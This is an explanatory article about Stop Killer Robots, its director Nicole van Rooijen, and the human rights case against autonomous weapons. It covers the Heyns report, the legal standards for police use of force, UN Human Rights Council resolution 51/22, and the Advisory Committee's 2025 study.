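# Nicole van Rooijen and Stop Killer Robots at the UN Human Rights Council

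## Who is Nicole van Rooijen, and why does a weapons campaign work in human rights forums?

Nicole van Rooijen has been the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, since January 2025. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that states regard as excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The coalition also argues its case at the Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 elected states in Geneva that debates and adopts resolutions on human rights, because police and border guards, as well as armies, could use these weapons. In October 2022 the Council asked its own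 expert advisers to study new military technologies and human rights, and the study followed in July 2025.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a Stop Killer Robots briefing paper for diplomats, defines the term by what happens between a person switching the weapon on and the strike, minutes or hours later. In that interval, sensor processing determines the specific object of the attack and its exact time and place, without anyone's approval. A commander may know that the weapon is searching a certain valley for armoured vehicles, but not which vehicle it will hit or who will be standing beside it. Any weapon can qualify if its users set it to work this way, so the term does not refer to a class of hardware as "landmine" or "drone" does.

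A remotely controlled weapon can look the same from the ground as an autonomous one. The operator of a piloted drone may be a continent away but still watches a video feed, picks the target and gives the command to fire. If engineers change the software so that the drone compares camera images with a target profile and attacks when they match, the same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapons system.

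AI that only advises a human comes earlier in the sequence. A decision-support system sifts surveillance data and proposes targets, and a person then decides whether to attack, perhaps with an ordinary bomb. The coalition keeps the two apart in its public statements. Speaking for it at the *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), Yanitra Kumaraguru said militaries were already using decision-support systems in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and treated the growing investment in autonomous weapons as a separate development. Stop Killer Robots says on its website that the distinction makes lobbying for a treaty more effective. In practice the difference is smaller than the definitions suggest, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds, with no means of checking it, exercises little judgement over any of them.

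Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* that some autonomous weapons have existed for years. These weapons operate within narrow limits on place, duration and surroundings. Guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship are the usual example. The campaign is worried about weapons without such limits.

### Meaningful human control and the treaty

The campaign's standard for any use of force is meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the system and its setting well enough to decide on, and answer for, each use of force. A weapon that strikes without final human approval can still meet this standard, depending on what the operator sets beforehand. Stop Killer Robots wants operators to understand how the system interacts with its surroundings, and to limit how long it runs, where it operates and what types of target it can strike, so that it does what they lawfully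 intend. An officer who switches on a ship's gun for ten minutes, over open sea, against objects flying at missile speed has more or less decided on each shot in advance, while one who releases a weapon to search a city for days for anything resembling a fighter has decided very little.

In *Our policies*, Stop Killer Robots gives examples of weapons that fail the test. One is a system whose users cannot limit where or how long it operates. Another is a system whose mission could change while it is running, without human approval, so that it covers a new area or attacks a new type of target. Many possible systems fall between these and the ship's gun, and the briefing paper gives no numerical limits for them. States would have to negotiate how many minutes or square kilometres are too many.

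The campaign wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons systems that do not allow for meaningful human control, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons systems, such as those that attack only missiles or vehicles, the treaty would require states to keep control in practice by understanding the systems and limiting the area and duration of their use.

The ban on targeting people would apply even to systems under human control. It would cover weapons that react to signs of a person's presence, whether that person is anyone at all, a particular individual or a member of some group. It would not cover a weapon designed to detect tanks, though such a weapon may well kill the crew. The campaign supports the ban mainly because of what it calls digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data that machines then act on, with harmful results. Better sensors would not resolve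 this objection, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, has a more practical argument. It finds it "difficult to envisage" combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, because civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, may be present wherever the weapons are used. A government that isn't persuaded by the argument about dignity could support the ban for the ICRC's reason, though perhaps only until it believed the weapons were accurate enough.

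### The coalition and its director

Activists formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. For much of 2025 the campaign described itself as over 270 organisations in more than 70 countries. By the end of that year it had grown to 301 organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

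A steering committee of members sets the campaign's strategy. It includes Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, disarmament groups such as Mines Action Canada and Article 36, and the scientists and lawyers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Human rights organisations have been part of the campaign from the start, which partly explains where it gets its arguments. Mines Action Canada used to manage the coalition's money and staff. Since August 2025 the campaign has operated as an independent Swiss association with its secretariat in Geneva, where both the Human Rights Council and the CCW's expert group meet.

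Van Rooijen came to Stop Killer Robots from the ICRC. In *Real Stories*, an interview published by the campaign, she says she worked there for over 15 years on protecting civilians in armed conflict, both in the field and in high-level negotiations. *Nicole van Rooijen*, a speaker's biography from ICCR, an American network of faith-based investors, lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan. Her last job at the ICRC was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. She is now responsible for the campaign's strategy and daily management.

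Her career had been in the law of war, but her remarks on taking the job already went beyond it. In Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director* she called for legal frameworks to keep pace with technology "in military and law enforcement operations". In her signed message in the annual report she described autonomous weapons as the endpoint of a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. She also announced there that the campaign had widened its work to decision-support and targeting systems. She presented this as the organisation's decision and said the treaty was still its primary aim.

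Much of what follows happened before van Rooijen arrived. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013, and the CCW talks began the next year. The Council requested the study in resolution 51/22 on 7 October 2022 (UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, 2025). The General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The campaign was also calling for a treaty before her appointment, and both bans appear in Stop Killer Robots' guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021). She has led the coalition from her appointment through the publication of the study and the CCW's review conference of November 2026. Even in this period, many of its statements are other people's work, as Kumaraguru's was.

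### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. It allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, within limits. They must distinguish fighters from civilians and spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

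International human rights law sets out what states owe people under their jurisdiction, in peace and in war. It includes the right to life, and outside armed conflict a state's agents may kill only when that is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target in wartime, but a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would be committing a grave violation, however dangerous the suspect.

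This difference matters for a machine. Software that could reliably recognise an enemy uniform would meet part of what the law of war requires, but it would be almost no help to a police officer, whose right to shoot depends on what a person is about to do and whether anything less would prevent it.

Human rights law and humanitarian law can apply together. Human rights law applies in both peacetime and wartime, as Human Rights Watch stresses in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025), so it covers every setting in which states might develop or use autonomous weapons. The right to life still applies in armed conflict, but judges look to humanitarian law to decide whether a battlefield killing was arbitrary. The International Court of Justice took that approach in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Other rights, such as privacy or a victim's right to a remedy, also continue to apply during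 conflict. The UN Human Rights Council called the two bodies of law complementary and interrelated in resolution 5/1 (2007), which set out its working methods. The Council therefore has grounds to discuss weapons of war, though some governments would prefer to keep that subject in disarmament meetings.

### What each forum can and cannot do

The Human Rights Council can take up any human rights theme, whether it arises in a war, at a demonstration or at a border crossing. The General Assembly elects its 47 members for three-year terms. A majority of members can adopt a text, so no single state can block one, and organisations like those in the coalition take part in sessions as observers. However, *Human Rights Council* (2017), a booklet by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), states that the Council's decisions are not legally binding. The Council can ask governments to act, commission research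 and appoint investigators, but it cannot forbid a weapon.

It also appoints special rapporteurs, unpaid independent experts who each report on one subject. Heyns was one, and *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credits him as the first UN official to warn about these weapons.

The Council commissions longer studies from its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts whom it elects. Under resolution 5/1, the Committee may not adopt resolutions or decisions, and it meets for at most ten working days a year unless the Council approves more. Non-governmental organisations are entitled to contribute to its work. The influence of a Committee study therefore depends only on its reasoning until states choose to act on it.

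The CCW's parties can add a protocol on a particular weapon, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers, and that protocol binds every state that accepts it. The main military powers are members, which is the strongest argument for working there. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 countries can block an agreement, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW's working group on lethal autonomous weapons, also decides by consensus. It can draft elements of a future instrument, but it cannot adopt one or give itself a mandate to negotiate one. At the November 2026 conference, states extended the talks to 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules.

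In the General Assembly all 193 UN members have a vote and no state has a veto. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for its third resolution on autonomous weapons. Like the Council's resolutions, the Assembly's are recommendations, and this one mostly urged the CCW's parties to finish their work. The Assembly can also convene negotiations on a new treaty by majority vote, a power that the CCW's critics in the Council value. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which two of the campaign's current staff, Clare Conboy and Elizabeth Minor, worked on. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from those negotiations and have never joined the treaty. The states that have autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty made this way.

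Besides its voting rules, the CCW's limited scope affects the choice of forum. Under Article 1, as amended in 2001, the convention covers international and civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so its expert group has concentrated on humanitarian law. A government could, for example, install a tower on a quiet border to detect people and fire on them without further orders. A CCW protocol could forbid an army to use that tower in war but leave the border police free to use it in peacetime.

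Human rights law applies to the tower in both cases, and the Human Rights Council is a natural place to say so, though it cannot outlaw the tower. Stop Killer Robots wants states to negotiate the treaty in a forum that is open to all of them and where no state can block progress with a veto or a consensus rule. The General Assembly fits that description far better than the CCW. States negotiating there could include policing and border control in the treaty's scope from the start if enough of them already saw these weapons as a human rights problem.

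## Why does the campaign call autonomous weapons a human rights problem, in policing and at borders as well as in war?

The Human Rights Council was the first international forum where states discussed autonomous weapons, on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, warned them of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause" in development. The report he presented already contained much of the human rights case that the campaign makes today.

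### The Heyns report of 2013

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, thought that an autonomous weapon might comply with the law of war if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. It might fail where it had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use such a weapon.

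Some of his objections would remain even if the machines performed well. He thought using a weapon should count as unlawful if nobody could be held responsible for what it did. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily once their own soldiers were safe, so that more people might die overall even if each war killed fewer. Above all, he asked whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, even an enemy soldier. He believed "a human being somewhere" had to make that decision and bear the weight of it, which would make the weapons unacceptable however much the technology improved.

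In a short passage on policing, he wrote that drones had already spread beyond recognised battlefields and that robots could follow. A government could use them to suppress demonstrations, fight a "war" on drugs or terrorise its own population, and he noted that robots do not question their commanders. Human rights law is stricter about killing than the law of war, so he expected machines to have particular difficulty complying with it.

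Heyns asked the Council to call for a moratorium, under which every state would stop testing, producing, transferring and using these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted the UN's human rights chief to convene a panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics, which would report within a year. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) records that by 2016 he was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

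### When the police may shoot

Bonnie Docherty, the senior arms adviser who wrote the Human Rights Watch report, examines six rights and principles, starting with the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major human rights treaty, forbids arbitrary killing. Two UN documents explain what that means for police: a code of conduct the General Assembly adopted in 1979, and basic principles a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but lawyers use both to interpret the Covenant.

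Under these standards, officers may use force only when it is strictly necessary, and only in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and their lawful purpose. They may use firearms against people only in a few situations:

- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life;
- to arrest someone who poses such a danger and resists, or to stop that person escaping.

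Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient. Intentional lethal use of firearms is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

Soldiers in combat work under looser rules. They may attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment, and they do not have to attempt an arrest first. They must still spare the wounded and the surrendering. Brehm (2019) notes in *Targeting people* that they also may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and that they must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their target.

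Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would fail each part of the standard for police use of force. To judge whether force is necessary, an officer reads tone of voice, expression and context, and can relate to the suspect as another human being. Judging proportionality requires weighing facts no programmer foresaw, and using force only as a last resort often means trying to talk someone down first. A suspect might behave differently in front of a machine, and the software could mistake fear for aggression.

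### A gun tower on a border

Suppose a country at peace puts a gun tower on a remote part of its border. In the evening a border officer switches it on and goes home. The software monitors a strip 200 metres wide. When the thermal camera detects a heat shape the size of a person, a loudspeaker orders the person to stop. If the shape is still moving ten seconds later, the gun fires. That night a deaf man walks into the strip. He doesn't hear the order and keeps walking, and the gun kills him.

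The killing is plainly unlawful. He threatened nobody, crossing a border without permission does not justify lethal force, and a patrol could have arrested him. But an officer who shot everyone who ignored the order would have broken the law in the same way. So far the fault is in the rule someone gave the machine, and putting the gun under remote control would not fix it.

Engineers could improve the rule. If the gun fires only on people carrying firearms, the deaf man lives, but a hunter may die, because carrying a rifle is not in itself an imminent threat. If it fires only on someone who is shooting at a border guard, it comes much closer to the standard, but autonomy itself is then the problem. The software still has to distinguish an attacker from someone shooting back in self-defence, stop when the attacker drops the gun, and hold fire if the guards can take cover. A guard on the spot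 makes these judgements as events unfold, whereas the officer who switched on the tower left them to software hours earlier, without knowing who would come.

If war broke out and enemy soldiers crossed the strip, the army could lawfully attack them without trying to arrest them. It would still have to keep the tower from firing on refugees, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. The original gun, which fires on anyone who keeps moving, would therefore be unlawful in war too.

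### Protest, discrimination, privacy, dignity and remedy

UN experts have been firmest about demonstrations. The Human Rights Committee, the independent body that interprets the Covenant, wrote in 2019 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless they establish that the use conforms with the right to life. In 2020, writing about peaceful assembly, it made no such exception and said police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly. The reasons, according to Human Rights Watch, are that the line between a peaceful and a violent assembly isn't always clear, a crowd may contain both kinds of people, and demonstrators carry gas masks and mock weapons to make a point. It adds that police may not use firearms to disperse a non-violent assembly, and that the mere threat of autonomous weapons could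 keep people at home.

Police also use tear gas and rubber bullets, which are meant not to kill. In June 2020 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, repeated a recommendation by special rapporteurs that police should never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly, even to apply "less-lethal" force. The CCW talks have "lethal" in their title, and Privacy International (2026) notes that some object to the word because it limits scrutiny of these weapons.

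The argument about discrimination starts from evidence that recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The systems misclassified light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, but one misclassified darker-skinned women more than 20 per cent of the time and the other two more than 34 per cent. If a weapon erred in the same pattern, some people would be more likely to be shot by mistake because of their skin colour or sex. The test dates from 2018 and did not involve weapons, so it does not show how often a weapon would err. In another example, an AI model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards and would have used force against a person travelling backwards in one, and more training data only increased the model's confidence.

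More data does help in other cases, but collecting it creates a privacy problem. Governments may interfere with privacy only when necessary for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. Human Rights Watch argues that AI weapons would need mass surveillance for their training, testing and use, and that mass surveillance is neither necessary nor proportionate. This argument holds for a weapon trained on people's faces, movements or phone records, but it barely applies to the gun tower, which needs a thermal camera but doesn't need to identify anyone. Privacy is therefore an argument against only some autonomous weapons, while the right to life is relevant to any that might be aimed at people.

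Human dignity, the idea that every person has inherent worth, underlies the other rights. The objection based on dignity is about how a person is killed. Human Rights Watch holds that whoever takes a life must be able to understand its value, and that software that matches a person to a target profile cannot do this.

The right to a remedy requires states to investigate unlawful killings, prosecute those responsible and compensate victims. A court can convict an officer who deliberately uses a machine to murder, but it is harder to convict anyone when the machine kills someone nobody meant to kill. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but she may have had no way to foresee what the software would do. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Suing the manufacturer takes money and technical evidence that victims rarely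 have, and American law shields military contractors from many such claims.

Heyns thought states could close some of this gap by assigning responsibility before using a weapon, by fitting it with recorders and reviewing the footage of every killing, or by relying more on state liability. The last option matters in human rights law because that law primarily binds states. The dead man's family could bring a claim against the government that built the tower without proving which engineer was at fault, though it might not send anyone to prison.

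### Van Rooijen's reasons and the coalition's

Van Rooijen also pressed the issue of accountability in June 2025. *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate 'killer robots'* (Lennon, 2025), a UN News article, quotes her asking, "Who is accountable? Is it the manufacturer?" She also asked whether it was the person who programmed the algorithm, and said that widespread use of the weapons would be a moral failure. A month earlier, in UN News' *'Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant'* (2025), she had given practical reasons to act quickly. Autonomous systems were becoming cheaper to develop, which raised the risk that both governments and armed groups would acquire them, and the consequences of inaction would grow with every delay.

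None of van Rooijen's remarks quoted in these two articles concerns policing or borders. Lennon attributes that connection to Human Rights Watch. In her message in the 2025 annual report of Stop Killer Robots, however, van Rooijen writes of investors who enable automated harm in law enforcement or on the battlefield. The coalition's vision statement in the same report mentions border control.

The coalition had linked autonomous weapons to policing and border control long before van Rooijen arrived. In November 2021 Amnesty International (2021) and the campaign released a social media filter, Escape the Scan, to show people "the future of war, policing and border control". Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). The term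 covers software used to make decisions about suspects or migrants as well as autonomous weapons, which are the extreme case. In a statement at the UN in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) said that a machine senses "a collection of data points" rather than seeing a human being.

In an interview that Stop Killer Robots published, van Rooijen said that, weapons aside, she worried most about companies and governments collecting and exploiting personal data to control people and manipulate their behaviour. This helps to explain why a weapons campaign takes an interest in surveillance. It also makes digital dehumanisation a very broad term, covering harms that a weapons treaty would not address, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a visa.

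### What police and border forces use now

Stop Killer Robots says on its website that there is "no doubt" that states will use these weapons in border control and policing. The best-known systems in use today do not fully match this prediction, for different reasons.

The closest example to the gun tower was a set of guard robots that Heyns described in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Samsung Techwin made them, and they detected people with infrared sensors. In 2013 humans controlled these weapons remotely, but they had an "automatic mode" that might have made them autonomous. They guarded a military frontier between two states that have never signed a peace treaty, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary border police force would do.

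In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. An officer steered the robot and others chose the target, so the killing was remotely controlled, but it shows that police will improvise a weapon from a machine bought for another purpose.

Other tools are used only for surveillance. Human Rights Watch reports that police and security forces have used drones to record and profile protesters in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory, and that companies sell video software they say can spot a weapon in a camera feed. But these tools could supply the sensing half of an autonomous weapon, and a government that already had them would only need to connect a gun.

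### Frightened people and obedient machines

People with guns make terrible mistakes, and Heyns himself set out the case for replacing them with robots. Robots would not act out of panic, revenge or spite, and they would not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if attacked. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within the law of war. Heyns noted that if such machines complied with the law better than soldiers, there might even be a duty to use them. The argument may be even stronger for policing, because officers often justify shootings as self-defence and a robot would have no life of its own to protect.

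Human Rights Watch replies that people can also uphold rights, and can understand and face the consequences when they don't. That is true, but it doesn't help someone killed by a frightened officer when a machine would have held its fire. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, have a better answer, because they accept for the sake of argument that machines follow the rules of combat more faithfully than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can let a lawful target go. The two lawyers think this capacity to do better than the rules require is central to restraint in war, and an army of perfectly obedient machines might instead kill everyone the law allowed it to kill.

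This reply is less useful against police robots. The law already forbids officers to kill unless they must, so there is less room for mercy beyond the rules. The question for police robots is whether a machine could meet that standard at all. Human Rights Watch considers it implausible that one ever could, but forecasts about the limits of software can go out of date quickly.

### Is dignity too vague?

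The argument from dignity does not depend on such forecasts, which is much of its appeal to the campaign, but dignity is hard to define. If it required someone to consider each victim as an individual, it would rule out most artillery, because a gunner who shells a position ten kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it. The law of war may still allow such an attack.

Heyns asked for less than that. He required a human to decide to use lethal force and accept responsibility for the resulting deaths. The gunner does so even without seeing a face, while somebody who switches on a weapon to search a city for days arguably does not. But the difference is one of degree, since the gunner may not know much either. A government could accept the principle and still say that its officers decide enough when they activate the weapon. Dignity therefore gives the campaign a reason to want human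 decisions about killing, but it does not settle how specific those decisions must be.

### Would a police ban need a weapons treaty?

A government could ban its police from using autonomous weapons without waiting for an international agreement. Human rights law already restricts police killings, and the Human Rights Committee has ruled out the use of these weapons at demonstrations. In 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, who later held Heyns's post, recommended that states voluntarily pledge not to use them domestically. He also wanted a treaty that included a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

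The case for including the police in a treaty is partly practical. A national ban on police use leaves companies free to make the weapons and sell them to less scrupulous governments, and a pledge is easy to withdraw. The Human Rights Committee's interpretations carry authority, but they are not treaties. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on development, production and use, in peacetime and in war.

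Weapons treaties can also exempt the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. Negotiators could easily write a similar exception for autonomous weapons, especially in the CCW, whose narrow focus Human Rights Watch (2025) criticises. The organisation proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a phrase that covers policing as well as war.

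## What did resolution 51/22 ask for, and what did the study find?

On 7 October 2022 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/22 without a vote. The Council asked its Advisory Committee to study how "new and emerging technologies in the military domain" affect human rights, and gave it three years to report. The resolution never mentions autonomous weapons, and the phrase it uses is broad enough to cover brain implants for soldiers as well as armed drones.

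The idea for the study came from the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee, which can propose research but needs the Council's approval to begin. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on its 27th session* (2022) includes a proposal from that February on digital military technology and human rights. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay then sponsored the draft resolution. None of the six was a Council member at the time. Any UN state can propose texts to the Council, but only members can vote on them.

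### The resolution and its draft

Most of resolution 51/22, printed in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2022), is preamble, in which states give their reasons for acting. One clause invokes human dignity and stresses "the imperative of a human remaining central in the use of force". Campaigners can read this as support for meaningful human control, but a defence ministry can reply that a human remains central whenever a commander chooses the mission and switches on the weapon.

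The Council also noted that military systems trained on data that does not represent everyone they will encounter can reproduce existing discrimination and behave unpredictably. It welcomed the work of human rights defenders and civil society organisations in drawing attention to these technologies. It told the Committee to seek the views of civil society as well as those of states, UN agencies, companies and universities, which gave the campaign and its members a formal way to contribute.

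In resolution 51/22, the Council did not mention autonomous weapons, meaningful human control, the CCW, a treaty, the police or borders. It also did not call for the moratorium that Heyns had requested in 2013.

The sponsors' draft of 30 September, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), also stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force". That phrase was removed within a week. It mattered for cases like the gun tower on the border, where the officer who switched the tower on and went home was arguably central to the use of force but did not decide to shoot the deaf man.

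Other edits also made the text less specific. The draft singled out "certain forms of automated decision-making" as a source of abuses, while the final version refers to technologies that rely on data sets, algorithms and machine learning. The sponsors' draft also mentioned the companies that design, make and sell military technology, but the Council kept only a general appeal to business.

The request to the Committee also changed. Under the draft, the experts would have taken into account discussions "about the applicable legal framework". The adopted text changed this to discussions "within the United Nations system". The original wording came close to inviting the Committee to say which law applies. Neither document explains the edits, but having less in the text about who decides and which law applies presumably made it easier to adopt without a vote.

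Despite the changes, the Committee's study has a section on the applicable law, discusses automated decisions at length and makes two recommendations to companies.

### How the Committee made the study

The Committee set up a drafting group, which by February 2025 included 14 of the Committee's 18 members. Buhm-Suk Baek of South Korea chaired it, and Javier Palummo of Uruguay was its rapporteur, the member who presents the text. In 2023 the Committee invited evidence from Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy, which specialises in humanitarian law and human rights. According to the Academy's *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2023), she spoke about the risks of using these technologies outside the field they were made for.

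The Committee also sent out a long questionnaire and received 22 replies, which is few given how many governments, agencies, companies and organisations could have answered. Palummo presented a draft on 18 February 2025. Three days later, the Committee told the group to finish it and agreed to send it to the Council once members had approved it electronically, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025).

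*HRC's "think tank" holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* (Raja, 2025) reported that the experts had found no international standards spelling out what human rights law requires for these technologies, and hardly any national rules. Both complaints were already in the draft and remained in the final version.

The final study, document A/HRC/60/63, is dated 14 July 2025. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee wrote it in English, and the UN's Arabic edition is titled *آثار التكنولوجيات الجديدة والناشئة في المجال العسكري على حقوق الإنسان* (2025). The Committee reviewed existing research, UN debates and the questionnaire replies, and considered how the technologies might develop. Because the Council had asked about so much, only nine of the study's 93 paragraphs form the section on autonomous weapons. Other paragraphs cover disinformation, biological weapons, AI in nuclear command,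 and lasers and microwaves used as weapons.

Early in the study, the Committee defines "military domain" as the setting in which armed forces operate and activities related to defence, "including security forces". This definition matters a good deal for the campaign because it allowed the experts to write about police and border guards, whom the Council had not mentioned. They also noted that many of these technologies have both military and civilian uses. Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, one of the contributions they received, also described the line between the two as increasingly blurred.

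### Definitions, control and responsibility

The Advisory Committee describes autonomous weapons as systems that can make decisions with limited or no human intervention. It adds that states have not agreed on a legal definition, partly because the degree of human involvement varies so much, and that the lack of an agreed definition makes regulation harder.

The term "autonomous weapon" can be applied very broadly. *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), a submission from the Australian Human Rights Commission, includes the POM-3, a Russian device many people would just call a landmine, because a seismic sensor detects movement within 16 metres and sets it off. A treaty that covered such devices would overlap with the existing ban on anti-personnel mines. To exclude them, negotiators would have to say what a weapon must do, beyond reacting to a sensor, to count as selecting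 a target.

The Committee reports broad agreement that humans must keep some role in controlling weapons, but says no specific international rule guarantees it. Governments and researchers have proposed limiting the types of target and the surroundings in which a weapon operates, and requiring human supervision. The CCW's expert group has discussed what "meaningful human control" means but has not settled it.

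The Committee then observes that human rights remain largely absent from the expert group's discussions, which is its most useful observation for the campaign. It refers to three working papers from 2020, 2023 and 2024 but doesn't count how often delegates raised the subject, so this is an informed impression more than a measurement. The observation does fit the CCW's limited scope, however, and the Council itself had asked the Committee for the study.

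According to the section on responsibility, suing the state may not solve the problem. In the expert group, states have agreed that a government is responsible for unlawful acts attributable to it, including acts that involve autonomous weapons, but they have said little about how to attribute what a machine does. The law of state responsibility is based on people acting on a state's behalf, and the Committee doubts that this is enough when a weapon behaves in ways nobody could have predicted. A state's duty to take precautions may not cover such cases either.

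The gun tower is the easier case, since a border officer switched it on and it did what its programmers intended. A harder case would be a drone that an army releases to hunt for tanks but that attacks a school bus, after years of tests in which it never made such a mistake. The government could accept that the drone was its own and still argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution and broken no rule. The Committee leaves this problem open and asks for clearer duties for developers, operators, commanders and states.

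States that have joined the 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts must check whether each new weapon would be lawful. The Committee wants these reviews to cover human rights as well as humanitarian law, and to involve lawyers from the design stage. Testing is difficult because an autonomous system adapts to its surroundings, so engineers have to try it in many different settings. The Australian Human Rights Commission sees a more basic weakness in the fact that governments carry out the reviews themselves, do not have to publish the results, and cannot be forced to comply by any institution.

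### The Martens clause

Some supporters of a ban argue that existing law already gives grounds for one in the Martens clause, which the Russian jurist F.F. de Martens introduced at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. The American branch of the International Law Association, in ABILA (2026), explains that he offered it as a compromise to protect people under occupation, including those who took up arms, where the treaties had no specific rule. Under the clause's modern form, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where treaties have no specific rule.

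No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so this looks like the kind of gap Martens had in mind. If a machine cannot show compassion and most people are repelled by the idea of it killing on its own, using it might offend both humanity and public conscience. Human Rights Watch (2018) wanted the clause to be central to the CCW's discussions. Many governments have since invoked it when calling for a treaty, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023).

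The Advisory Committee reports this argument without adopting it. It notes that people often treat the clause as a basis for regulating autonomous weapons rather than prohibiting them, and that some opponents of a ban question whether it has legal value at all. (It also places the clause in the wrong Hague treaty, the one on settling disputes peacefully. The clause is in the preamble to the convention on land warfare.)

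The sceptics have a point, because although the clause plainly prevents a government from arguing that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed, it is much less clear that it can outlaw a weapon by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause applied to them but did not conclude that international law banned them in all circumstances. Public conscience is also hard to establish, since opinion polls, UN votes and religious leaders' views might all count as evidence. The clause is therefore a better argument for negotiating a treaty than for claiming that states don't need one.

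### Police and borders

Three of the study's four paragraphs on law enforcement and border control are about surveillance. Police and border agencies increasingly use AI to watch people, predict their behaviour and identify them by their faces or other physical features. Vendors and governments promise quicker emergency responses and smoother border crossings. The Advisory Committee warns that facial recognition is prone to misidentifying Indigenous people and people of African descent, especially women, and that governments and companies may share the data without people's consent. Drones and cameras that track individuals from a distance also threaten freedom of movement and assembly.

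In the fourth paragraph, the Committee observes that public debate about autonomous weapons has mostly concerned war, but that interest in using them for border management and domestic policing is becoming clear. It recalls that police work under stricter rules on force than soldiers do. This is the campaign's argument in brief. Its inclusion in a UN study gives it more authority, but the passage adds no new evidence, since the Committee names no country that has bought or tested such a weapon for its police.

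### The recommendations

The study ends with eleven paragraphs of recommendations, of which 84 and 87 matter most here. In paragraph 84, the Committee calls on states to consider human rights law in any multilateral negotiations on new military technology. It insists that discussions of autonomous weapons, such as those of the CCW's expert group, include that law. It also mentions the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations on disarmament.

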